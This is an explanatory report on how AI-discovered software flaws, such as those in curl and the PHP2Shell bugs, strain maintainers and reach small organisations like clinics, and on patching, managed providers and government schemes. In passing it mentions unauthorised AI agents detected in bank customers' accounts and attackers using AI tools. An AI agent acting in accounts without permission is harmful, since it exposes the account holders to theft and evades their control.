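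In July the curl project refused all vulnerability reports for a month. Its maintainers rested and caught up on other work, and Stenberg knew of no emergency that the pause had caused. The project had promised to keep helping paying customers during the break, but no company was worried enough to sign up for a support contract. Since 26 October the maintainers have handled flaws of low or medium severity in public, hoping that outsiders will share the work. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws before users get the fix.

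By November 2026, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly as many as its reward scheme had uncovered in almost seven years. Almost all were of low or medium severity, so few would have put a clinic in much danger. Fixing them still makes curl safer, but at the current pace the project could lose its maintainers.

These counts depend heavily on who decides what a vulnerability is. On 5 November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. About 91% of the reports therefore described a real problem, close to the 94% that outside firms had found across Anthropic's findings. But only 11% described what curl considers a vulnerability.

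Many of the 4,458 unpatched findings on Anthropic's dashboard may likewise be fairly harmless. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs, and its maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability. In a neglected project, a larger share of the findings would probably be serious, and fewer people would be available to fix them.

### Money and credits for maintainers

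Anthropic donated $4 million when it launched Project Glasswing. Of this, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and its associated project Alpha-Omega, and the other $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, which has its own projects. The much larger sum in usage credits was for all participants in Project Glasswing, including some of the world's richest companies.

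In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) says maintainers will get the AI tools for free. Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, expects the models to reduce maintainers' workload by writing patches as well as finding flaws. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux maintainer who had been sceptical, told Zemlin that some AI-written patches were "pretty good".

Maintainers who want this help can't always get it. Alpha-Omega offered Stenberg access to Mythos Preview, and he signed a contract, but weeks passed and the access never came. Eventually someone who already had access to the model scanned curl instead. The scan reported five vulnerabilities and about twenty ordinary bugs, and curl's team confirmed one of the vulnerabilities. OSS-Scanner was easier to join. One of curl's maintainers applied in late October, and Anthropic soon accepted the project.

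Free scans don't fund the time that maintainers spend on the results. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, reports that in June an engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, finished a week-long study of curl and left the team 22 more issues to examine. Anthropic's donations of $4 million, if divided equally among the 680 projects that had received its reports by November, would give each less than $6,000. The organisations can concentrate the money where it is most useful, and Alpha-Omega is helping maintainers sort through bug reports. However, the donations could pay for a full-time maintainer at only a small fraction of those projects.

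Stenberg would like more of the companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts, which already pay for some of its maintainers to work full time. He has little hope that many will. A company gets the same repairs whether it pays or not, so each can leave the cost to others. Stenberg admits he envies projects that once shipped a disastrous bug, because the publicity brought some of them enough money to hire engineers.

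### Packages with no maintainer

Some open-source projects no longer have anyone maintaining them. IT Brew cites an estimate by the security company Sonatype that up to 15% of the open-source components in companies' software are end-of-life, meaning that nobody is ready to patch them. AI can find a flaw in one of these components and even write the fix, but nobody will release it.

In *The Maintainer of Last Resort*, Lorenc proposes an organisation that would step in when a package's maintainer could not be found or could not fix a flaw in time. It would make its own copy of the package, patch it and publish the new version in the online registries where programmers already look for software. It would also deal with later flaws until the original maintainer came back or a fixed end date arrived.

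Lorenc expects that, without such an organisation, people who find flaws will publish patches wherever they can. Large cloud companies would collect the patches they needed for their own private copies, and other firms would sell competing versions. A small software company would then have to work out which version was safe, and attackers could easily add a malicious one.

Lorenc estimates that five engineers could handle one to two thousand fixes a year, at a cost of $2 million to $4 million. This assumes that most reports arrive with a good patch and that checking and releasing it takes a couple of hours. If the engineers had to write most of the patches, they might manage only a few hundred. Lorenc calls both figures guesses. curl's experience supports the lower figure, since its maintainers usually had to do more than approve the suggested patch, and they already knew the code.

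Lorenc is the chief executive of Chainguard, which sells secure versions of open-source software and would profit if companies worried more about abandoned packages. Chainguard plans to run the service at first on its own systems with its own staff. It promises to work in public and, if the idea succeeds, to hand the service to a neutral organisation and help fund it. Until then, users would have to trust one company to decide when a maintainer had taken too long.

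The greater danger is that someone might break into the service. Everyone who relied on it would install whatever it published, so an attacker who controlled it could reach them all at once. Lorenc thinks this would be worse than never having built the service, but that a service that fell behind would leave users no worse off than they are now. The latter claim may be too optimistic, because companies might keep using an abandoned package for longer if they believed somebody was maintaining it.

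Lorenc would start by repairing only the latest version of each package, but concedes that this is almost certainly not enough, because much critical infrastructure runs older versions that are hard to upgrade. If a clinic's patient-records system contains an older version, the clinic will not benefit until its supplier rebuilds the system with the repaired one.

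## How a software fix reaches, or fails to reach, a machine

A maintainer's new release doesn't protect a machine until someone installs it. For a typical web server, a Linux distribution first packages the release, and then the server's administrator installs the package and restarts the software. Large companies automate most of this work. At a clinic, each step may have to wait until someone with other duties has time.

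### Why trailing-edge organisations patch late

Murphy and Stone think most of the debate about whether AI favours attackers or defenders is really about companies like Google, which can quickly turn a new technique into working defences, while the organisations they call trailing-edge can't. In the British figures they cite, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Many firms also haven't automated important security work, so even an urgent update needs a person. Replacing their old software is expensive, and better AI does not make it much easier.

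For a long time, spending little on security was a reasonable gamble, because skilled attackers were scarce and police sometimes caught those who did the most damage. Companies tended to spend more only after a break-in.

Murphy and Stone expect AI to make this gamble fail, because attacks will be cheaper and attackers will exploit flaws sooner. An attacker can start using a new model on the day it comes out, while a company has to buy it, connect it to old systems and train someone to use it. Catching up with today's best defenders would not be enough, because attackers will be faster by then. For example, a firm that installs every update 14 days after its release is safe if attackers need a month to turn the update into an attack, but is exposed for 13 days each time if they need only one day.

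In Britain, 32% of businesses have a policy of applying software updates within two weeks. This figure may understate how well small firms keep their software updated, because a firm without a policy may have laptops and online services that update themselves.

### A contest under equal conditions

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI is better at attacking or defending when neither side starts at a disadvantage. In each of 23 matches on Hack The Box, a website where people practise hacking, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines. Each team had 15 minutes and two AI agents running Claude Sonnet 4, one to attack the opposing team's machine and one to repair the team's own.

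Of the 46 teams, 25 (54%) patched at least one vulnerability and 13 (28%) broke into the opponent's machine, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But a patch that stops a hospital's records system from working is not much use, so the researchers also applied stricter tests. Only 11 teams (24%) patched something while keeping every service available, and only seven of those (15% of all teams) also kept the attacker out. Neither figure was significantly different from the 28% that broke in.

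With only 46 teams, the study could easily have missed a real difference, so it does not prove that the two sides were equal. The model also dates from May 2025, and newer models may be better at attack than defence, or the reverse. Still, attackers had no clear advantage under the same conditions.

Those conditions were much easier for defenders than a clinic's would be. Each defending agent had the administrator's password for its machine and could change anything on it. It didn't have to discover that the machine existed, wait for a supplier or get anyone's permission. If AI defenders can roughly keep up under these conditions, the gap between the bank and the clinic probably comes mostly from deployment, the work of getting a fix onto real machines. The contest could not test this directly, because every team was allowed to change the machines it defended.

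Some organisations are slow to patch for good reason. Fourteen of the 25 teams that patched something failed to keep their services fully available. A bank can test a patch on a copy of its system first, but a clinic with one server must either install it untested or wait.

### PHP2Shell: two years from first signs to a patch

In October 2026, websites running on PHP, a free programming language for web servers, all needed the same patch at once. Researchers had found two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take control of a server without a password. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that roughly 70% of websites whose server language is known use PHP, including Wikipedia and WordPress blogs.

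PHP limits how much memory each request to a website can use. If a request hit that limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. The second flaw could make PHP use memory that had belonged to a previous visitor's request. An attacker who controlled what was in that memory could make the server run commands. Almost every request passes through the affected parts of PHP.

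In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of the language's developers, explains what went wrong. One of its developers noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem found in an outside audit. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed repair had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing websites or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. Work stopped and restarted for months because the security team had too few people and made decisions by consensus, a delay the Foundation calls a "structural failure".

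AI tools then showed how dangerous the flaw was. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of an OpenAI programme and found a critical flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol. Calif reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz found another way to exploit it two weeks later. The patch came out 71 days after Calif's report.

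PHP had few people to write the fix. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and Foundation contractors with limited time and money. Daubois had joined only in July. The Foundation's lead security post was a six-month, grant-funded job (Laravel News, *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team*). Between July and October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. By the end, people were working on PHP2Shell at weekends and around the clock.

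### The leak, and who could prepare early

The project planned to release the patch on 22 October. It gave Linux distributors and similar companies an advance copy so that their users could update as soon as the flaws became public. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, helped prepare protections, and Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, took part in the planning. Such warnings can also help people who don't receive them, because a filter on Cloudflare's network can block an attack on a clinic's website before anyone has patched the server. A clinic whose server connects directly to the internet did not have this protection.

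At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' official reference numbers began to spread online, along with a wrong severity score. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that one person who broke the embargo was a forum user who did not know about the restrictions. At around 20:00, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working against real targets. It deleted the video, but copies were already circulating.

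The project brought the release forward by only one day. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) explains that distributors were still packaging the fix, and an immediate release would have left many users with no easy way to install it. Experts could have built the new version themselves, but everyone else would have had to wait while attackers studied the changes.

Something like this happened anyway on a smaller scale early on 21 October, when Chainguard, whose chief executive, Lorenc, proposed a "maintainer of last resort", gave its customers the repaired software before the agreed time. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, the PHP Foundation complained that attackers could now examine the fix while every other user was still waiting for it. Lorenc said that reports of attacks had justified the decision, but Barnes (2026),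 in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, thinks those reports don't hold up.

Some attackers may have known about the flaws even before the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) describes a suspicious request about 16 hours before the patch, recorded by the security firm's honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attacks. OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That could still be true if someone with advance notice had told others about the flaws, but then the warning meant for defenders would also have helped attackers.

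OpenAI has since proposed a five-stage plan for handling flaws found by AI. The plan lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. Maintainers have less reason than a security company to favour paying customers, but curl's maintainers also promised their paying customers advance notice of a serious flaw.

### The day of the patch

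On 21 October the PHP project released fixed versions of the four branches it still supported, 8.2 to 8.5. Greig reports that hundreds of organisations took their websites offline while they updated, though Scribner puts the number at dozens. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) describes banks and airlines in Japan suspending services. Taking a website offline is one of the few defences that cost nothing to buy, but somebody still has to hear the warning and know how to do it.

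Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and millions by the following day. A team at the security start-up Tolmo said it had built a working exploit in less than a day. This supports Murphy and Stone's point about speed. PHP's developers took ten weeks to produce the fix, and even a firm that installed it within the standard two weeks could have been exposed for 13 days to anyone as quick as Tolmo.

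### Servers that no longer get official fixes

On 20 October, the day before the fix, the internet-scanning company Modat found 4.38 million PHP services on about 1.9 million machines (*Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Of the services whose version Modat could read, 79% ran branches that the PHP project no longer supported. PHP 7.4, which reached its end of life in 2022, was more common than any supported branch.

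People stay on old versions of PHP because upgrading can break their websites. A clinic's booking page might depend on a feature that newer versions have removed, and the person who wrote the page may have left years ago. The clinic would then have to pay a programmer to rewrite something that, as far as its staff can see, works well.

However, this doesn't mean 79% of PHP servers were open to this attack. The table combines Modat's counts with OffSeq's list of affected and fixed versions.

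| PHP version | Services | Share | Situation after 21 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.x and 5.3 | 599,326 | 14% | Too old to contain these two flaws |
| Other 5.x versions, and 7.0 to 7.3 | 1,629,161 | 37% | No official release, and no repair on OffSeq's list |
| 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 | 1,245,235 | 28% | No official release, but repaired source code exists |
| 8.2 to 8.5 | 897,379 | 21% | Official fix |

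The third row exists because Linux distributions often back-port repairs, which means copying them into older versions they have promised to support, without changing the main version number. A scanner may therefore report an old version on a server that has the fix. Some distributions may also have repaired versions in the second row, which includes a few very old 5.x versions that never had the flaws. That row's 37% is therefore probably too high for the share of services with no fix. It equals 43% of the services with affected versions, fairly close to an estimate by Cisco's research group Talos, quoted by Greig, that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch.

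A back-port released as source code is only useful to someone who can build and install it. A hosting company can do that once for thousands of customers. A clinic that runs its own server may be no better off in the third row than in the second.

Modat's sample may also exaggerate the neglect, because almost every service it counted displayed its PHP version, which careful administrators often hide. Google's VirusTotal found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000, or 15%, showed an end-of-life version number. The true share must be higher, because most of the other addresses did not show their version.

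A count of services is also a poor guide to who owns them. One machine can run several services, and one service may host hundreds of small websites or an abandoned test page, or run on a large company's forgotten server. A server with an affected version may still be hard to attack, because the attack depends on how the owner has set up PHP and the software around it.

### Patching by branch, country and network

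Even owners who could get official fixes were often slow to install them. All four supported branches had received a new release on 24 September. Nearly four weeks later, 25% of services on the newest branch, 8.5, were running it, compared with 6.5% on the oldest, 8.2, and 14% across all four. Back-porting hides some updates here too, and an ordinary September release attracted far less attention than PHP2Shell. But people who had recently moved to a new branch were the quickest to install its updates, which suggests that most of the slower servers had nobody looking after them closely.

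The United States had the most machines running PHP, about 428,000, followed by China with 152,000, Japan with 140,000 and Germany with 130,000. These figures show where the machines are, but a small charity in one country can easily rent a server in another, so they cannot show which countries' organisations were most exposed.

Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* records when a server that used to report an affected version first reports a fixed one, and breaks the results down by branch, country and network. The breakdown by network is probably the most useful for comparing small organisations with large ones, because a network usually belongs to a single hosting, telephone or cloud company. If thousands of servers on one network change version on the same day, the company has probably updated them all. If they change a few at a time over several months, the company's customers are probably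 doing the work themselves. Like Modat, though, Censys relies on the version that a server reports, so it can miss back-ported fixes.

### Automatic updates and self-managed servers

When a small organisation rents space on a shared server, the hosting company installs PHP, and one overnight update can protect every customer on a supported branch. An organisation that rents or owns a whole server usually has to update PHP itself or set the server to update it automatically.

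Suppose a host manages 10,000 small websites, 8,000 of them on supported PHP branches. If it updates PHP on the first night, only the 2,000 on older branches are still exposed in the morning. If the same 10,000 organisations ran their own servers and 32% patched within two weeks, at least 6,800 would still be exposed then. The real difference for PHP2Shell is unclear, since some hosts are slow to update and some self-managed servers update automatically.

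Owners can also misunderstand what automatic updates cover. WordPress, the most popular program for building websites, can update itself but not the server's copy of PHP, which it needs to run. WordPress' *Critical PHP Security Release* (2026) therefore urged site owners to act immediately, but a shop owner who had switched on WordPress updates could reasonably have thought there was nothing left to do.

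Automatic updating works best within a release branch, where new versions are supposed to change as little as possible. A host can move a website from PHP 8.4.26 to 8.4.27 without asking. Moving it from 7.4 to 8.4 could break it, so hosts often wait for the customer, who may not understand the request or have the money to act on it. Organisations that most need someone else to update their software are also more likely to have old websites that no one can update safely.

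Relying on a host also carries a risk, because a late patch leaves all its customers exposed at the same time. A bank can write patching deadlines into its contract, while a clinic paying a few dollars a month may not even be able to find out which version of the software it has. But a host that patches properly protects clinics that would never have done it themselves, at almost no extra cost per clinic.

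Customers benefited from this again in November. Two days after the PHP2Shell patches, somebody disclosed another critical PHP flaw. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reported that the project was about to fix it, and PHP's *News Archive* (2026) lists new security releases on 19 November. For almost four weeks, attackers could read about the flaw while even the best-staffed bank had no official patch for it. When the patch arrived, organisations that had paid a technician to update their server in October had to pay for another update.

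### What attackers achieved

On 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said they had not seen a successful attack. Thomas Caspers, the BSI's vice-president, said the flaws seemed harder to exploit than expected and that the agency had thought attackers would move much faster.

The number of attempts kept growing. By the morning of 26 October, a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries on its honeypots and other sensors, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Of those addresses, 171 had gone beyond probing and were sending code to run on the server.

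Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 cases in which attackers gained control of an unpatched honeypot, or decoy server. Karimi had set it up to make the attack easy, with a single process handling all requests. On a normal server, several processes share the work, which makes it harder for an attacker to predict what will be in memory. The result shows that attackers had a working exploit, but they might not have been able to use it on most real websites.

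On 23 October the research group Unit 42 linked PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency, but withdrew the statement two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in. As of 26 October there was no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation.

That changed within two days. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported on 28 October that China-linked hackers had used PHP2Shell against targets in four countries. They compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network with links to the US government. The hackers seem to have been pursuing particular targets rather than breaking into every server they could find.

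In late November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another PHP flaw, which let attackers take over a server by interrupting PHP while it was saving a visitor's session. By then, at least one group had used PHP2Shell successfully, but the attacks reported in October and November fell far short of the mass takeover of websites that people had feared.

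### "Black October" and predictions of disaster

Security specialists used the name "Black October" for a series of incidents around the same time. Besides PHP2Shell, Scribner mentions disruption to platforms used by programmers, data leaks from public schools and break-ins at public companies. Banks also detected unauthorised AI agents in customers' accounts. Scribner adds that many organisations had so far limited the damage and avoided large-scale real-world harm.

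PHP2Shell did not cause the immediate catastrophe that some people had predicted. How much this should reassure a clinic depends on why it didn't, and there are at least two plausible reasons.

The attack was difficult, but that is a weak long-term defence because a single skilled team can do the hard part and then sell or publish the result. SC Media UK reports that the security company Trail of Bits has a private exploit. Its chief executive calls the exploit "production-grade" and says it works on standard server configurations under load and ends with complete control of the machine. If criminals built something similar for ordinary WordPress sites, attacking a small website could cost them almost nothing.

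The other explanation is that defenders were ready. They had ten weeks to write the fix and prepare filters, and many organisations patched or shut down their websites within hours. If this preparation was the main reason, the warnings helped prevent the predicted disaster. That would be a good argument for early access programmes, since AI companies and a few security firms gave everyone else a chance to patch. But machines with no filter in front of them and no fix available benefited least, and they are still online.

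Attackers may also have broken into small websites without anyone reporting it. A business whose site runs on a neglected server is unlikely to check the server's logs, and a criminal may keep quiet and sell the access later. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told SC Media UK that new ways of exploiting the flaws would probably appear for many months.

The PHP project will stop issuing security fixes for version 8.2 on 31 December 2026, and 343,669 of the services in Modat's October scan were running it. If none of their owners upgrade by then, the share of services on branches the project no longer supports would rise from 79% to 87%.

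## Running security with few staff and little money

Organisations need people to install updates, detect intruders, decide how to respond and get systems running again. AI can do much of the detection, but many organisations have nobody to handle the response and recovery.

### One alert at a small clinic

Suppose a clinic with 20 staff buys AI monitoring software. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the software detects that someone has logged in to the receptionist's account from abroad and is copying patient files. It emails a warning to the clinic.

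In some small organisations, the person in charge of computers mainly does another job. Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that supports American local governments, gave the school nurse and the town clerk's grandson as examples in Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level* (2026). An analyst on duty at a bank would read a security warning within minutes, but a clinic's practice manager might not open one sent over the weekend until Monday.

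The manager then has to judge whether this is an attack or the receptionist working from a hotel on holiday. A phone call would settle it, but most warnings are false, and checking them takes time. If staff log in 10,000 times a year and the software wrongly flags 1% of logins, the clinic gets 100 false warnings, which take 50 hours to check at half an hour each. A manager who has already checked thirty false warnings may well ignore a real one.

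If the manager recognises the attack, someone needs the authority to stop it. Locking the receptionist's account does little harm. Disconnecting the patient-records system might save the files, but it would leave doctors without medication lists, so the manager may want the owner's permission. The technician who knows how to disconnect the system probably works for its supplier and may be unavailable at weekends.

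Software could avoid the delay by acting on its own. The World Economic Forum's *Can cybersecurity withstand the new AI era?*, an opinion article, recommends products that automatically cut infected machines off from the network, so that a small company doesn't need a specialist, but it gives no results from companies that have tried them. In *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by contrast, the US Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal policy for Congress, suggests that policymakers could require a person to authorise any consequential action by AI security software. Waiting for that authorisation might take a few minutes at a bank but the whole weekend at the clinic.

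The clinic could authorise the software in advance to lock an account or isolate a single laptop at any hour, but require a person's approval before it acts on the records system. Someone would still have to be available by phone to give that approval.

### How many firms use AI for security

On 26 October 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published figures on the use of AI for security in 2025. *As business turns to AI for cybersecurity, individuals expand privacy protection* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 26.7% of large firms used AI for security, compared with 9.6% of medium-sized firms and 3.7% of small ones. The table compares these shares with the shares of firms using AI for any purpose. The figures for any purpose come from an earlier OECD release (2026) and, for medium-sized firms, from ICSB's *SME AI adoption gap widens*.

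| Share of firms in 2025 | Small | Medium-sized | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI for any purpose | 17.4% | 29.5% | 52.0% |
| Used AI for security | 3.7% | 9.6% | 26.7% |
| Security users as a share of AI users | 21% | 33% | 51% |

Large firms were three times as likely as small ones to use AI at all, and large firms that used AI were 2.4 times as likely as small firms that used it to apply it to security. Together, these differences account for the sevenfold gap in the use of AI for security. If small firms took up AI as widely as large ones, but the same share of small users applied it to security as now, more than half of the gap in percentage points would remain.

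Gibson's growth rates imply that the share of all firms using AI for security rose from about 3.1% in 2023 to 5.3% in 2025. Over the same period, small firms' use of AI in general rose from 7% to 17.5%, while large firms' use rose from 30.4% to 52.1%, according to ICSB, an international small-business association. Small firms therefore fell a further 11 percentage points behind, but they caught up in relative terms, as large firms went from being over four times as likely to use AI to about three times as likely.

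None of these figures measures protection, as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Large businesses are far more likely to use AI for cybersecurity*. The clinic that reads its alert on Monday would count as a user, but a shop whose email service uses AI to block fraudulent messages may answer no because it doesn't know this. Official surveys of this kind also usually leave out firms with fewer than ten employees, which are the great majority of firms.

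The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) covers over 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries. Of these, 61% used at least one AI application, according to Inc. Arabia's *OECD report 61 percent of SMEs use AI*. This is much higher than in official statistics because the OECD found its respondents through online platforms, and they were more familiar with technology than most small firms. Even so, 76% of the AI users were "novices" who used basic tools for isolated tasks. Lack of time, maintenance costs and skill gaps held many firms back, and those obstacles are probably greater for firms the survey did not reach.

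The World Economic Forum found that small organisations lack cyber expertise more often than large ones, and that the shortage was even more common in the public sector, at 57%, and among non-governmental organisations, at 51%. Its survey has a similar weakness. Of the 804 business leaders surveyed in 92 countries, 316 (39%) were chief information security officers, according to BusinessGhana's *Cyber Enabled Fraud Is Now One of the Most Pervasive Global Threats*. Hardly any organisations employ such an officer, so the small organisations in the survey are probably much better staffed than the average clinic.

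### What a small organisation needs first

A firm can have good security without buying any AI. Nordqvist suggests that a small retailer may need secure logins and a way to recover its data more urgently than another source of alerts it can't investigate.

The most useful login measure is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Many email services include it at no extra charge. Microsoft estimated in 2023 that it reduced the risk of someone taking over a business account by about 99%, though the benefit may now be smaller because criminals have become better at tricking people into giving up the second proof.

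Basic security measures also work against attackers who use AI. GAO describes a case from February 2026 in which an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign. The attacker reportedly used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to break into devices. The devices had weak passwords, and nobody had switched on multi-factor authentication.

Backups limit the damage once an attacker is inside. A clinic that can restore its records has less reason to pay a ransom, though a backup does not help with files the attacker has already copied. Someone has to test the backup, or the clinic may discover during an attack that it stopped working a year ago. The backup also has to be somewhere an attacker on the clinic's network cannot reach.

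Even some people who sell security to small firms advise them to start with basic measures. Vaisakh Sreedharan, who runs a security company for such firms, discusses an FBI warning that hackers were using an AI tool called ARTEX in *FBI's ARTEX AI Warning* (2026). Sreedharan concludes that most small and medium-sized businesses should patch faster and improve basic monitoring instead of buying a new AI product.

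### Paying a provider to keep watch

Monitoring a network is expensive for a small organisation to do alone. *Bridging Cybersecurity Gaps in Small Business Security Operation Centers* (2025), published by CSIAC, a US Defense Department information service, describes AI as an aid to the analysts in a security operations centre, the team that watches a network. Few small organisations have such a team. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five employees, allowing for holidays and illness. At $80,000 each, they would cost $400,000 a year.

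A managed security provider runs security for many customers at once, so they can share the cost. If 200 clinics split $400,000, each pays $2,000. AI can help a small staff serve that many clinics. If each clinic produces about 100 warnings a year, the provider receives about 55 a day. Checking them at half an hour each would take nearly 28 hours, more than one analyst on duty could manage. If AI correctly dismissed nine in ten, the rest would take under three hours. A clinic might therefore gain more from its provider's AI than from any it could buy itself.

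Providers usually charge a monthly fee for each user or device. Monitoring for small firms often costs roughly $10 to $30 per device per month, so a clinic with 25 devices might pay between $3,000 and $9,000 a year. That is more than its share of the analysts' pay, because the fee also covers the provider's software, sales and profit. Many providers also set a minimum fee, which can price out the smallest customers.

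A cheap contract may cover only detection and alerts. If the provider sends an alert at two in the morning, the clinic has nobody to read it. Nordqvist therefore advises customers to agree with their provider on who receives alerts, who can respond and how quickly. Allowing the provider to lock accounts without asking may help the clinic more than better detection would.

Evidence that managed security providers reduce harm comes mostly from companies that sell the service. In 2025 Sophos compared 282 insurance claims and found that the average was $75,000 for organisations with a managed detection service and $3 million for those with only ordinary computer protection. Early detection probably explains some of the difference, since it can stop an attack before encryption begins. But the typical claim by a small American firm is about $38,000, according to Verizon's insurance data, so a few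 very large losses must have raised the $3 million average. The comparison also includes only organisations that claimed, so it cannot show whether customers of managed services suffer fewer attacks.

### When attackers break into the provider

A provider needs administrator access to its customers' machines to repair them, so anyone who takes over the provider's account gets the same access. In January 2025, attackers sent an administrator at one provider an email disguised as a login alert from ScreenConnect, a program for controlling customers' computers remotely. Sophos reports that the attackers captured the administrator's password and used it to launch ransomware on the provider's customers.

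The companies that supply the providers are an even better target. In July 2021 a ransomware gang exploited a flaw in remote-management software made by Kaseya. The attack reached fewer than 60 providers directly and up to 1,500 businesses through them. Coop, a Swedish supermarket chain, closed hundreds of shops because its tills stopped working.

ConnectWise, which makes ScreenConnect, disclosed a breach of its own in 2025. The head of one provider that used the program told CRN that ConnectWise had not contacted the provider directly, and that the provider's own customers would ask questions it could not answer (*ConnectWise Confirms ScreenConnect Cyberattack, Says Systems Now Secure*). A clinic that relies on such a provider may be the last to hear that someone has been inside its network.

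AI could make such attacks faster. Sreedharan reports that the FBI, in its warning, linked ARTEX to a more recent breach at ConnectWise that exposed customers' Microsoft 365 logins. Arete's *Threat actor leverages AI to breach FortiGate devices* attributes that breach to a group that was also running a worldwide espionage campaign. Arete was tracking about 4,100 internet addresses that might be hosting the tool. Lojo (2026), in *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk*, describes a separate warning from Google that AI agents stole thousands of login details within hours, a danger to providers as well as to users of cloud services.

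Using a provider can still be the safer choice. Suppose 200 clinics each have a 10% chance of a breach in a year when they manage alone, so about 20 are breached. With a shared provider, each clinic's own risk falls to 2%, but the provider also has a 2% chance of a breach that exposes every customer. The average falls to about eight clinics breached a year. In most years only about four are breached, but about once in fifty years all 200 lose their systems together and need emergency help in the same week.

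### Security built into cloud services

An organisation that uses a large company's email and file storage can rely on that company's security team to patch the servers, filter messages and switch on protections for every customer. Microsoft, for example, turns on basic precautions, including multi-factor authentication, for new business customers. In 2022 it reported that organisations with these defaults had 80% fewer account break-ins than its business customers overall.

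Microsoft did not assign the defaults at random, and new customers may differ from old ones in other ways. The comparison is still more persuasive than most evidence about small organisations because it counts break-ins. The protection needs no specialist to run it and costs nothing extra, but more advanced monitoring is often a paid addition. In 2025 Microsoft listed Defender for Business, which monitors laptops and phones, at $3 per user per month, or $720 a year for the clinic's 20 staff. Someone at the clinic would still have to act on alerts the software could not resolve.

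Like managed providers, cloud services concentrate risk. In May 2026 criminals exploited a flaw in Canvas, a program that schools and universities use for teaching. Cleaveland writes that the attack disrupted classes for 30 million users at over 8,000 institutions and exposed private messages between students and teachers. Even a school that had secured its own computers could have had its messages exposed.

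### Britain's Cyber Essentials

Governments can also tell small organisations which precautions to take and reward those that take them. Since 2014 the British government has backed Cyber Essentials, a certificate for organisations that have five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on who can access what, and defences against malicious software. To qualify, organisations must patch serious flaws within 14 days. Backups are recommended but not required, although they are one of the best defences against ransomware.

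To get the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. In 2025 this cost £320 plus tax for organisations with fewer than ten employees. A more expensive version adds a technical inspection. British organisations with a turnover below £20 million that certify their whole business can also get free cyber insurance. The insurance includes a helpline for use during an attack, and this could be the most valuable part for a clinic with nobody else to call at night.

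The government reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials make 92% fewer insurance claims. Few programmes for small organisations have evidence of actual outcomes like this. But organisations choose to apply, and those that do are probably more careful to begin with, so the scheme's own effect is likely to be smaller than 92%.

Only a few per cent of British businesses hold the certificate, and an organisation with outdated machines may have to replace them before it can pass. Large customers can increase take-up by requiring the certificate from suppliers, as the government does for some contracts, but a supplier that can't afford new machines might lose the work.

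Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also offers free services. Early Warning alerts organisations that have signed up when outside data suggest that a machine on their network is infected, but someone at the clinic still has to read the alert. The centre's filter for public bodies needs less attention because it automatically blocks connections to known malicious websites. Counts of users, notifications and blocked connections show how active these services are, but not how many break-ins they prevent.

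### American local governments after the cuts of 2025

For years the US federal government paid the Center for Internet Security to run a free service that shared warnings among state and local governments. The service had about 18,000 members. In March 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, cut about $10 million from the centre's funding, and its agreement with the centre ended that September. The centre then began charging members. CISA also lost about a third of its staff that year.

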